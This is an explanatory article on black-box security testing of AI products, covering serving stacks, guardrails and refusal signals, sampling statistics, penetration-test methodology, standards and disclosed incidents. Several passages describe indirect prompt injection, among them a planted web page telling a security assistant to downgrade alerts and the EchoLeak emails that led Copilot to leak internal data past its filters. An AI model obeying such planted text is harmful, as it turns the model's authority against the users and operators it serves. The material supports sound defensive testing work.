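# Black-box security assessment of AI products and inference about their internal mechanisms

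## What an AI product is made of and what an outsider can see

Black-box security assessment is the testing of a deployed AI service by someone who can use it but cannot see its internals. The tester may be a consultant hired by the operator, an academic, a regulator or an attacker, but can send and receive only what an ordinary customer can. From replies, error messages and delays, testers try to work out how the service behaves and often also what produces that behaviour, such as which model answered, what instructions it had and whether a filter intervened.

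Inferring a chatbot's internal mechanisms is hard because a chatbot is rarely just a model. An AI product is the whole deployed service, meaning one or more models plus the software, instructions, filters, data sources and tools around them. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) count prompt templates, filters and serving software among the separate projects behind a single reply. The reference stack they assembled from 48 open-source projects depends on 11,508 further packages.

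Suppose a pupil asks a school's homework chatbot a harmless question, such as how factories make flu vaccine, and the chatbot replies that it can't help with that. Nearly every part of the product could have produced the refusal.

### From the user to the model

The pupil types into a client, the web page or app on the pupil's device. The client sends the message to the operator's servers, perhaps with the earlier conversation and an account identifier. A tester who controls the device can record everything it sends and see what comes back, but can't see what happens on the servers.

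In many organisations the request next reaches a gateway, which is middleware between applications and model providers. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway at the payments company PayPal, which serves more than 12,000 developers and gives access to more than 100 models. It authenticates the caller, reads the name of the requested model, looks up where that model runs and checks whether the caller may use it. It then fetches the provider's credential, applies rate and spending limits, and translates the request into the provider's format. For some uses, a data-protection layer also scans the prompt for personal or payment data. It can block the prompt, remove the sensitive parts or replace them with placeholders. In the last two cases, the model receives different text from what the user wrote. If the data-protection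 check cannot finish, the gateway rejects the request, so a rejection can result from an internal fault as well as from a policy decision.

Little of this is visible from outside. In a benchmark, PayPal's gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds, which is hard to notice when a model takes seconds to write an answer. Response headers are more useful. These are short labelled fields sent with a reply, which a chat window does not normally display. OpenAI's *API Overview* lists headers for a request's unique identifier, the processing time in milliseconds and the caller's remaining allowance. Some gateways add their own. LiteLLM's *Response Headers*, the documentation of a widely used gateway, lists the number of retries, the number of fallbacks to another deployment, and the base address of the provider behind the gateway. Such headers reveal a good part of the serving arrangement, but only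 if the operator passes them on to customers.

A router may then choose the model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT had a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the router chose based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests, such as to think hard. Smaller versions took over once a user hit a usage limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a subscription that still switches models this way, moving users automatically to GPT-5.6 when they exhaust their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance.

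Providers can also route messages for safety, and they have differed in how much of this routing they disclose. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test in which individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics went to a different model (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Users could ask ChatGPT which model was active, but The Decoder reported that they were not notified of a switch. Anthropic's Claude apps display a notice when the model switches and label the reply with the model that wrote it (Anthropic, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*). The pupil's refusal might therefore come from a more cautious model than the one named on the page.

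Before any model runs, the product assembles its input. It puts the operator's standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message. A retriever may add passages from a database or search index. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes the retriever's purpose as supplying context that the model's fixed training lacks. To build the index, an operator splits documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so the software can look up the passages closest to a question. The operator can update the documents at any time without changing the model, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, so answers may change while the model stays the same.

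The tester sees the user's message and the reply, but normally not the assembled input. Token counts, where a service returns them, indicate the input's size only roughly, because the provider reformats the text before it reaches the model and parses the model's output before returning it. Anthropic warns developers that its counts will not match the visible content one to one, and that even an empty reply has a non-zero output count.

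### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the sampling temperature, which the operator or the API customer may set. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete.

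Suppose the model is about to begin its answer to the pupil and only three tokens are possible: "Vaccine" with logit 2, "First" with logit 1 and "Sorry" with logit 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. If "Sorry" always leads to a refusal, the chatbot refuses this question about one time in eleven. The probability of "Sorry" falls below 2% at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 19% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks the highest-scoring token practically every time. So how often the same model refuses the same question depends on a setting that the outsider usually cannot see.

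The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. For "Vaccine" at temperature 1 it is about −0.41, and values closer to zero mean more likely tokens. The log-probability of a whole reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. At temperature 1, the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, which is 1 for "Vaccine" and "First". The absolute level of the logits can't be recovered from log-probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Some services return log-probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, but many return only text.

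### Tools, guardrails and the reply

The model may use a tool, such as a code interpreter or a web search, for part of the work and then continue with the result. The user sees one answer even though the model may have run several times. Anthropic's API reference page *Crear un mensaje* states that the limit on output length applies to each run, so a tester can see the total output for a request with tools exceed the limit that the customer set.

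Guardrails are filters or classifiers, separate from the main model, that check its inputs or outputs. The term is not used consistently. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026) applies "guardrail" to any constraint on what a model may do, including one written into a template, and reserves "prompt guard" for a model that inspects prompts. The narrower definition above is more useful to a tester because it distinguishes refusals by the model itself from those by a separate filter. Products often have both. OpenAI's notes on GPT-5.6, for example, list protections trained into the model alongside real-time checks.

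A block looks different depending on the provider. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three forms of refusal. Microsoft documents how OpenAI models behave on its Azure cloud, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents how the guardrails it offers to customers behave. In the table, 200 is the standard web code for a request that succeeded, and 400 is the code for one that the server rejected as invalid.

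| Service | What the caller receives | Responsible part, by the provider's account |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Code 200, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping | A classifier that runs alongside the model |
| Anthropic API | Code 400 | Validation of the input, including copyright checks |
| Anthropic API | Ordinary text that declines | The model itself |
| Azure OpenAI | Code 400, with a message that the prompt triggered the filter | The content filter |
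| AWS guardrail, on a blocked input | A message that the operator wrote in advance | The guardrail; the service discards the model's inference |

A refusal of the first type can contain a lot of information. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows a sample refusal with a policy category, 412 input tokens and no output tokens. One category is biology, and Anthropic acknowledges that beneficial work in the life sciences can trigger it, which would fit the pupil's question about vaccines. But this information goes to the school's software, which calls the API, and the pupil sees only what that software displays.

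There are other reasons to read them with caution. A tester may be unable to tell a message the operator wrote in advance from one the model composed. Intermediate software can also relabel the signal. For example, Inspect, the testing tool of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports Anthropic's "refusal" as "content_filter". The provider's documentation may also be inconsistent. Elsewhere in its developer material, Anthropic states that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both have "refusal" as the stop reason, which contradicts the first and third rows of the table. A tester who relies on that field should first check it against requests whose outcome is already known.

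Content that doesn't come from the user can also trigger a guardrail. Anthropic's checks in its consumer apps cover everything the model reads, including memory, connected services, search results and files. A virology passage fetched by the retriever could get the pupil's question blocked, even though the question alone would pass.

The cause may also lie in earlier requests. OpenAI runs additional safety checks on some cybersecurity and biology requests, which can slow the response. An account that has recently sent many risky requests may face these checks on every request for a while, whatever the subject. Anthropic's API does something similar for customers who use its fallback feature, which passes a declined request to a second model. For about an hour after a request is declined, later turns of that conversation can go straight to the second model. Testers routinely send suspicious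 requests, so their earlier probes may alter the behaviour they are trying to measure.

### Three levels of access

How much of this chain a person can inspect depends on their access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, August 2026) proposes definitions of access for investigators who reconstruct incidents, and these definitions serve security testers equally well.

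- **Black-box access** covers inputs, outputs and externally observable behaviour, including timing. Anything deeper requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model.
- **Grey-box access** adds the deployment: logs, system prompts, the retriever's documents, records of tool use and the configuration that ties the parts together. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data remain out of reach.
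- **White-box access** means possession of the weights, together with the training data and the process that produced the model.

The levels describe what a person can obtain, whatever their job title. They are simplifications, since an investigator may have logs but not the system prompt, or weights but not the training data.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an invented incident in which an AI assistant at a financial advisory firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider, with white-box access, can trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The firm, with grey-box access, can show that the suspicious document in the retriever's store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. An outside regulator can establish that the harmful pattern is systematic, but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the text it was given.

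*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) draws the lines differently and counts sampling probabilities as grey-box information. On the definitions above, log-probabilities that any customer can request are outputs, and a test that uses them is still a black-box test. Readers comparing two assessments should therefore check what the testers received. Whether black-box access is enough for an audit is a separate dispute, but the paper also points out that outsiders cannot study an input or output filter apart from the rest of the system. Labelled refusals ease this limitation somewhat, although the label is the provider's own statement and the tester cannot independently confirm it.

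### Three kinds of claim

A behavioural claim says what a product does under specified conditions, for example, "On 3 December, from a new account, the homework chatbot declined this question in 9 of 20 attempts." Black-box access is enough to support such a claim. Others need the date, the account and the exact wording to check it, and the provider may have changed the product by the time they do.

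A component claim says that a particular part of the product is present or responsible, for example that a guardrail blocked the question. The refusal alone does not establish this, since the system prompt might confine the chatbot to mathematics, or the model might have learned in training to avoid the topic. If a tester sends the question straight to the underlying model and gets a good answer, that is evidence about the model but shows rather little about the school's chatbot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls judging a whole system from one part of it an abstraction error.

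A mechanism claim is about how a component works internally. If a guardrail did block the vaccine question, it may have matched the word "virus" against a list, or a trained classifier may have given the whole sentence a high risk score. The difference affects how much even an insider could learn by inspecting the guardrail. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish artefacts that people write, whose behaviour one can work out by reading them, from trained artefacts, whose behaviour one cannot infer from inspection alone. A word list is an artefact of the first kind, while a classifier is one of the second.

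*False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a complaint on Microsoft's support forum, shows how the evidence can weaken as claims move from a product's behaviour to the component responsible and then to that component's mechanism. A developer building a French-language chatbot wanted it to ask new users whether they preferred the formal or the informal form of address, but reported that the service returned an error. The error message attributed the block to the content filter and gave the label "Sexual (medium)", which is good evidence that the filter was responsible. Microsoft describes the filter as a set of neural classifiers that sort text into four categories of harm at four levels of severity. This explains where the label comes from, but not why the filter applied it to a question about French pronouns. The classifier might associate informal address with intimacy, but one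 blocked sentence is not enough to test that.

### Null hypotheses and p-values

Because software draws tokens at random, two sets of replies may differ by chance. Statistical tests calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Suppose a tester suspects that the word "virus" makes the homework chatbot more likely to refuse. The tester asks the vaccine question 20 times with the word and 20 times without it, and counts 9 refusals with it and 2 without.

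The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no effect, in this case that the word makes no difference to the refusal rate. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the 40 outcomes, 11 of them refusals, were written on cards and dealt at random into two piles of 20, the refusals would split 9 to 2 or more unevenly, in either direction, in about 3% of deals, so the p-value is about 0.03. Many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, though this threshold is only a convention.

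A p-value is calculated by assuming that the word is irrelevant, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean that there is a 3% chance that the word is irrelevant. A large p-value also does not prove that two things are the same, since 20 attempts may be too few to reveal a modest difference.

The shuffle also assumes that one attempt does not affect the next, which account-level checks can make false. If the tester sends all the "virus" questions first and these put the account under extra scrutiny, the later questions in effect go to a different product. Sending the two versions in random order, and from fresh accounts where the rules of the test allow it, reduces the problem.

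Even a clean result supports only the behavioural claim that the word changes the refusal rate. A guardrail, a line in the system prompt or the model's training could produce the difference between 9 refusals and 2.

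## How an external security test of an AI product is run

The procedure for testing an AI product from outside comes from penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises testers to attack its systems as a real intruder would. NIST, the US standards agency, described the procedure in its 2008 technical guide to security testing, Special Publication 800-115.

NIST divides a penetration test into four phases. During planning, the parties agree on rules and goals and management gives written approval, but testing has not yet begun. During discovery, testers collect information about the target, such as addresses and software version numbers, and compare it with databases of known vulnerabilities. In the attack phase, they try to exploit what they have found. A successful attack often reveals further systems, so the testers return to discovery. Reporting takes place alongside the other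 phases and produces the written plan, the testers' logs, and a final report that rates the risks and explains how to reduce them.

### From a weakness to a path

A penetration test differs from a scan in having an attack phase, in which the tester tries to exploit weaknesses. A vulnerability scanner only reports that a weakness may exist, and NIST warns that scanners have high false-positive rates. In most penetration tests, the testers look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would.

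Suppose a scan of the school's homework chatbot finds an outdated web server and an error message that reveals an internal address. Each might be harmless on its own. If testers can combine them to read other pupils' conversations, the school has an urgent problem, and the testers can report which step to block. Otherwise, the school can fix both in its next round of maintenance. The school could not tell which situation it was in from a list of weaknesses alone.

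Penetration tests are expensive because they need skilled people, and they can disable systems. NIST therefore suggests that one a year may be enough, with cheaper scans in between. Testers can also agree to stop before a step that would cause damage.

An attacker can harm the users of an AI product without breaking into anything, and the older criteria for success do not cover this well. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes a wider criterion, under which an attacker penetrates a product by causing AI-governed behaviour that defeats an operational objective, provided that the attack is feasible for the kind of attacker the testers have specified. AI-governed behaviour is anything the product does that a trained model materially shapes, including summaries, rankings and tool calls. An operational objective is an outcome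 or constraint that the product should preserve even under attack. To claim success, a tester must demonstrate that something an attacker could really do causes the behaviour, and that the behaviour defeats the objective.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues explain their workflow using an imagined assistant in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for intrusions. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up information about threats, recommends how severe each incident is and can start predefined response procedures. Destructive actions need human approval. They report no results from a real system.

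### Authorisation and scope

A test starts with a written agreement, often called the rules of engagement. According to NIST, it specifies which systems testers may attack and which they must leave alone, which techniques they may use, when they may work, whom to call, and how to handle any data they obtain. It also covers what happens if they come across a real intruder. The testers list the addresses of their own machines so that administrators can tell the test from a real attack.

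For an AI product, Allahbakhsh and colleagues want the agreement to state which behaviours the testers may challenge and how, in addition to listing the machines. It should say, for example, whether testers may inject prompts, alter documents that the product retrieves, create artificial tickets or trigger tools. Without such permission, they may have to test only the infrastructure and would then miss the main ways of making the product misbehave.

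The operator may not be able to authorise every part of the test. NIST notes that when part of a system runs on someone else's network, that network's owner usually has to consent in writing too. This applies to many AI products, because the operator rents the model from a provider. A school, for example, can permit attacks on its own chatbot, but it cannot waive the provider's terms.

The parties also have to choose whether to test the live product or a copy. NIST advises using a copy when a test might interrupt the service or expose personal data, but adds that copies usually differ from the live system, so testers can miss vulnerabilities. OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a nonprofit foundation for software security, recommends testing with the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. It also tells testers to send attacks through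 the product's ordinary interface, with its filters in place.

NIST allows administrators to set their monitoring equipment to ignore the testers' machines when that suits the test's goals. If an AI product's guardrails were set to ignore the testers too, the testers would learn little about what a real attacker would encounter.

### Threat model, objectives and surfaces

A threat model states who the attacker is and what that person can do. In the security-operations example, the attacker is an outsider who has no login, cannot read the system prompt and cannot change the model. But the attacker produces some of what the assistant reads, because attacking a network leaves traces such as file names, web addresses and email headers, and the attacker chooses the wording of many of them.

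The threat model limits what testers may claim. An attack that requires changing the model's weights does not show what an outsider who can only send email could do. Whether an attack is feasible also depends on the deployment. For example, a comment on a support ticket is a realistic way to attack the product if the public can submit tickets, but not if only employees can.

The objective must be specific enough for a test to show that the product violates it, which "The assistant should be trustworthy" is not. Allahbakhsh and colleagues use the rule that no high-severity incident may be downgraded, closed or left out without sufficient evidence and confirmation by a human analyst. Testers then identify the behaviours on which the rule depends, including the severity recommendation, the summary, the order in which incidents appear and the suppression of duplicates. Requiring human approval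 for destructive actions does not protect these incidents, because an analyst cannot rescue an incident that the assistant has pushed out of sight.

Next, testers list the surfaces through which the attacker could influence those behaviours. Some are conventional, such as exposed servers and stolen passwords. Others are the product's ordinary inputs, including log entries, web pages, emails and the output of tools. In the example, the attacker puts text on a web page that resembles a software update page. The text is an instruction to treat related alerts as false alarms. The assistant retrieves the page while investigating the incident. If it follows the instruction instead of treating the text as evidence, the attacker has carried out an indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model will later read.

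The assistant has used its legitimate authority for the attacker's benefit, without any server crashing or password leaking. Security researchers call this the confused-deputy problem.

### Failure criteria and scenario tests

Before running anything, testers write down what will count as failure. Otherwise, they could send a few hundred inputs, pick the strangest reply and call it a vulnerability. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list five failures for the assistant:

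- It lowers a high-severity incident below the threshold for escalation.
- It leaves relevant signs of compromise out of the analyst's summary.
- It recommends closing the incident despite evidence of compromise.
- It starts or recommends a procedure without escalation when escalation is due.
- It presents the attacker's text as authoritative grounds for lowering the severity.

Clumsy wording in the summary does not count, nor does a severity rating that an analyst would merely have set differently. The list is slightly wider than the objective, because the assistant could omit one sign of compromise, or repeat the attacker's text, and still escalate the incident to a human. A strict tester would report that as a susceptibility, not a penetration.

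Testers first establish a baseline by giving the assistant a known alert without the hostile page and checking that it rates the alert as severe and recommends escalation. According to OWASP, without a baseline testers cannot distinguish a control that fails under attack from one that never worked. They then add the page and submit the same alert or an equivalent one. Because the model's output varies, they repeat the test under both conditions and report how often each result occurs.

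A negative result can be misleading if the hostile text never reached the model. OWASP therefore recommends putting the test document through the product's real intake process and confirming that the retriever finds it before testing whether the model acts on it. An outside tester who owns the web page containing the text can check the server log to see whether anything fetched the page, but the log doesn't show whether the text reached the model.

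A product that resists an attack in one message may fail after ten, so OWASP advises running single-message and multi-message attacks separately. It also recommends sending harmless requests to check that the defences do not block ordinary users.

To automate the work, testers pair each input with a rule for detecting whether the attack succeeded. In one of OWASP's examples, the input asks for a person's phone number, and any series of digits in the response counts as success. A model that invents a number would trigger this rule without leaking anything. A more reliable method is to plant a fictitious record with a unique number and look for exactly that number. For products that can take actions, OWASP considers checking for consequences, such as an unexpected outgoing message, generally more effective than scanning the model's text.

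### Evidence, repair and retest

A finding should be more specific than "the model was fooled". Allahbakhsh and colleagues want a report to identify the attacker's capability, the attack surface, the scenario, the behaviour, the objective that failed, the operational impact and the remedy. The report should also give the number of trials, the success rate and the test conditions, including the model version, system prompt version, retrieved documents, tool permissions and sampling settings.

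A black-box tester cannot supply some details of a test, such as the version of the system prompt or the retrieved documents. The tester can record the exact input, the time, the account, the visible reply and any request identifier in the response headers, and the operator can use the identifier to find the matching log entries. NIST advises testers to log every test with its time, tool, commands and source address. These records also help the operator trace a test, and they protect testers when someone blames them for an unrelated fault.

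Allahbakhsh and colleagues sort the results into five outcomes. *Confirmed penetration* means the full path works often enough to support the claim. *Conditional penetration* means it works only under particular configurations or permissions. *Behavioural susceptibility* means an attacker can influence the product but has not yet defeated an objective. *Non-security model failure* means the product goes wrong without any feasible attack. In the fifth outcome, the testers observe no penetration, which shows only that the scenarios they tried failed under the assumptions they made.

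The first two outcomes can be hard to tell apart, because every confirmed result depends on some configuration and a black-box tester may not know which one. If the attack on the assistant works on Monday and fails on Thursday, the operator may have changed a document, a setting or the model. The tester can report both dates and leave the classification open until the operator has checked.

To fix the flaw, the operator could mark retrieved text as untrusted, compare the summary with the alert's structured fields and require a human to confirm every reduction in severity. A filter for the exact phrase used in the test would be easier to add, but the assistant would be just as likely to follow a page that worded the instruction differently.

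OWASP's general procedure ends with a retest, which can reveal an incomplete repair. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) gives an example from Langflow, an open-source platform for building AI agents. It reports that an IBM bulletin of 28 October 2026 described a flaw that let a visitor without an account obtain an administrator's session. Earlier fixes had shortened the life of the login tokens but left this route open. A retest that only measured the tokens' lifetime would have missed the flaw. Testers should therefore attempt the original harm again, by the original route and by close variants.

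Even a successful retest soon goes out of date, because operators change models, prompts, documents and tools, and any of these changes can invalidate the result. OWASP recommends rerunning tests regularly, and at least before each deployment. NIST's yearly interval seems too long for a product that changes every week, although running automated scenarios between the yearly tests can make up for much of this.

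### Is the definition too wide?

The definition rightly excludes errors that nobody induced. If the assistant misreads an unusual but innocent log, or the homework chatbot refuses a question about flu vaccine, the operator has a quality problem. The refusal becomes a security finding if an outsider can cause it for every pupil by planting a virology passage in the documents that the retriever searches. Pupils see the same reply in both cases, so the definition has to depend on whether an attacker has a feasible way to cause the bad output, not on the output alone.

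"Operational objective" is the weaker part of the definition, because a vague objective turns ordinary deception into a breach of the product. Suppose the objective is "accurate triage", and an intruder disguises an attack so well that any competent analyst would rate it harmless. The assistant reasons correctly from the evidence and rates it harmless too. An adversary has now induced AI-governed behaviour that defeats the objective, which is a penetration under the definition, even though the assistant has no defect that anyone could repair. The narrower rule about evidence and human confirmation avoids most of this problem.

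Someone also has to write the objective. An operator could choose one that its product is sure to meet, and a tester paid by results could choose one that the product is sure to fail. Users may want something different from either. For example, a pupil may persuade the homework chatbot to write a whole essay, which is what the pupil wants but defeats the school's purpose. Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that objectives are partly normative and list how to specify them as an open research problem. Fixing the objective in the agreement before the test at least prevents anyone from adjusting it to fit the results.

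The definition by Allahbakhsh and colleagues is too narrow in one respect. It requires AI-governed behaviour, so read literally, it does not cover a thief who copies the chatbot's database through a flaw in its web server without affecting the model. Yet they present conventional penetration as a special case of their concept. Testers can solve this by keeping the older criteria and adding the new one, so that both unauthorised access and induced behaviour count as penetration.

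### What the published standards require

OWASP publishes two relevant sets of guidance, neither of them binding. The testing page described above is part of its AI Exchange and lays out eight steps: set objectives and scope, understand the system, identify threats, develop scenarios, run the tests, assess the risks, prioritise and mitigate them, and validate the fixes. For agents, meaning products that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, OWASP also advises testers to decide beforehand which layers they will test and how thoroughly, and to report anything they leave out as a finding.

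The AI Exchange also recommends testing whether a product controls its tools properly by sending crafted calls straight to the access controls, bypassing the model. An outsider often cannot do this. If the only barrier is a sentence in the system prompt, OWASP does not count it as enforced, because an injected instruction may override it. A black-box tester can sometimes provoke a forbidden call through conversation, but if the model declines, the tester does not learn whether the access controls would have stopped the call.

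The other publication is the AI Testing Guide. Srivastava reports in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* that version 1.0 appeared in November 2025. The OWASP repository lists 32 tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for data. They range from prompt injection and model extraction to bias, hallucination and over-reliance by users. The guide is deliberately broad, combining security, privacy and responsible AI under the heading of trustworthiness, according to Practical DevSecOps, a training company.

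A security tester needs to select from the 32 tests in the OWASP guide. A hallucination test can reveal a serious defect that involves no attacker, which Allahbakhsh and colleagues would classify as a non-security failure. Other tests concern poisoned training sets or the theft of a model during development, where an outsider has little to examine. A firm that promises a black-box assessment "according to the OWASP guide" should therefore say which tests it ran.

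CREST, an international accreditation body for security firms, launched a scheme in August 2026 to assess firms that test AI systems (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). The assessment covers a firm's technical expertise, staff competence, methods, governance, quality controls, tools and the evidence behind its conclusions. The firm must already hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing or apply for it at the same time. Its tests must cover the whole system, including prompts, retrieval, memory, tools and the downstream systems that the AI's output affects.

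Buyers could easily confuse this scheme with the accreditation that CREST (2026) opened on 28 July 2026 for firms that use AI in their own testing work. A firm could be good at using AI tools to test ordinary websites but know little about testing a chatbot. Neither accreditation certifies the product under test.

### Different layers need different evidence

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) divide the attack surface of an AI product into four layers in *Securing the AI Agent*, a June report from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent. They argue that each layer needs its own detection method because each requires a different kind of proof. The table gives an example for each layer.

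| Layer | Example of a finding | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | A model server accepts requests from anyone | A response that identifies the server, and a request that succeeds without a login |
| Protocol and tools | A tool runs commands hidden in its input | Analysis of the code, or a live call with a harmless visible effect |
| Application or agent behaviour | An agent discloses a credential during a conversation | The full conversation, and proof that the credential is real |
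| Model | A model complies with dangerous requests when the user encodes them | Results over many requests and encodings, with a judgement on each reply |

At the infrastructure layer, software can do much of the testing with fixed rules. Yang and colleagues built a scanner with more than 1,400 vulnerability rules for over 75 AI components. They describe rule matching as nearly free of false positives. This is compatible with NIST's warning about scanners, because a rule can reliably recognise a known program from its response without showing that an attacker can exploit it. The operator may have patched the program without changing the version number, or may have blocked the vulnerable function. A match is therefore evidence that the component is present, but testers still need to demonstrate that it is exploitable.

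Many scanners check whether a program is older than the fix by comparing version numbers, a method that relies on a standard numbering pattern. Some AI projects number their builds in a single sequence or offer only a "latest" version that keeps changing, so a scanner may flag a fixed program as vulnerable or miss a vulnerable one. Yang and colleagues therefore separate verified findings from those based on a version number and those that are only inferred.

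Fixed rules help less at the protocol layer because an attacker can disguise an instruction as ordinary documentation in a tool's description, which the model treats as trusted text. Yang and colleagues use a language model to audit these descriptions and the code behind them. They had to defend the auditing model against prompt injection because it also processes hostile text.

Weaknesses at the application layer appear only in use, so testers cannot tell from the code whether ten polite messages would persuade an agent to reveal a password. The transcript is the main evidence, but the agent may have invented the password it gave. Yang and colleagues check for this with canary tokens, unique markers that should appear in a reply only if the agent has disclosed them.

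Testing the model layer is partly a statistical problem, because one harmful reply is weak evidence of how easily the model can be made to produce others. The model is also the hardest layer to isolate from outside, because requests to a finished product test its guardrails too.

### Two disclosed assessments

In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their emails and documents. The researchers showed that an outsider could email an employee instructions meant for Copilot. When the employee later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and pass internal data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

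The attack first had to pass a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for external links and a restriction on the sites that the page could contact. A weakness in any one of these might have looked minor if listed separately. Microsoft gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711, repaired it on its own servers and stated that no customers had been affected. Customers therefore had nothing to install and little to inspect. An outsider can confirm that the old attack no longer works, but cannot tell which of the defences changed. EchoLeak is one of five example incidents in OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025).

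The findings of November 2026 come from the security firm Alt Security, which used an AI tool named Peter to test several products built around the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI assistants to databases and other systems. *Anthropic開源協定爆資安漏洞 企業內網與原始碼恐遭入侵* (何, 2026) reports that the researchers bypassed authentication in an AWS MCP server, a program that provides such a connection. In Ruflo, an open-source platform, and in a tool for code repositories, they found flaws that could expose internal networks or credentials.

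AWS confirmed the flaw in its server and published a fix on 27 October. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that all five vulnerabilities Alt Security has made public have fixes. Many of the dozens it reported privately were still unfixed. The researchers reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems.

AWS confirmed the bypass, so it is the best supported of these claims. Alt Security is the only source for the number and severity of the private findings, and nobody else can check them until the details are public. It has a good reason to withhold the details, since publishing them would help attackers before the repairs are ready. But it also sells security, so it benefits commercially from reporting a large number of findings. Most of the described flaws are conventional. Bypassing a login does not depend on how a model behaves, and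 a test limited to prompts would probably have missed it.

Flaws of this kind can recur across many organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports a researcher's account that Google, JPMorgan, the software company Weaviate, a French government agency and an Indonesian city all fixed the same server-side request forgery flaw in their MCP servers. Such a flaw lets an attacker make a server send requests, possibly to internal systems that the attacker cannot reach directly.

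Reporting a flaw privately achieves little when the program no longer has a maintainer. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that coding agents install abandoned MCP servers that appear in their training data, and that nobody is repairing the serious flaws in these servers.

### Permission and disclosure

Testers hired by the operator work under a contract. NIST recommends involving lawyers before any intrusive test to settle liability, confidentiality and privacy. Independent researchers often have no contract, and they may violate a provider's terms of use, lose their accounts or, in some countries, risk prosecution under computer-misuse laws. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice instructed federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main American computer-crime law. That policy does not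 stop companies from suing, and it is less clear how far it covers researchers who test a chatbot for bias or dangerous advice.

Providers' terms can restrict the inferences that black-box testers want to make. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use prohibited users from trying to discover the underlying components of its services, including its models, or bypassing protective measures. An invitation to report bugs may not lift these limits. OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays for reports of vulnerabilities, excluded the content of model prompts and responses when it opened in April 2023, so a researcher could earn a reward for reporting a broken login but not a jailbreak.

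*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reporting of AI flaws lags far behind practice in software security. It proposes standard flaw reports, rules of engagement for researchers, and broad disclosure programmes in which providers offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. It also proposes shared infrastructure that distributes each report to everyone the flaw affects. This could be useful for a flaw like the MCP weakness, which five organisations had to repair separately, and for a jailbreak that works on models from several providers, where a report to one company leaves the others exposed.

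HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, published a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. An organisation that adopts it treats good-faith AI testing as authorised, promises not to take legal action over it and grants limited exemptions from its terms of use. The safe harbour covers only systems the organisation owns or controls. If the school adopted it, a researcher could test the school's chatbot in good faith without fear of legal action from the school, but would still need to read the terms of the company that supplies the model.

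## Measuring failures that happen only some of the time

Suppose a tester plants a fictitious pupil record in a school's homework chatbot, persuades the chatbot to reveal it and saves the transcript. The transcript shows that the leak can happen with that wording, on that day and from that account, but it shows almost nothing about how often. If the tester asked only once, the 95% confidence interval for the leak rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. If the tester asked 500 times and kept the only success, the estimated rate is 0.2%, but the transcript would look the same.

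### When one failure is enough

Many security findings only need to show that a failure can happen. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes some red teaming (adversarial testing of AI systems) as a kind of "existence proof", which finds examples of bad behaviour without trying to measure how often it occurs. In a public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and the first finding NIST reported was that at least one attack had succeeded.

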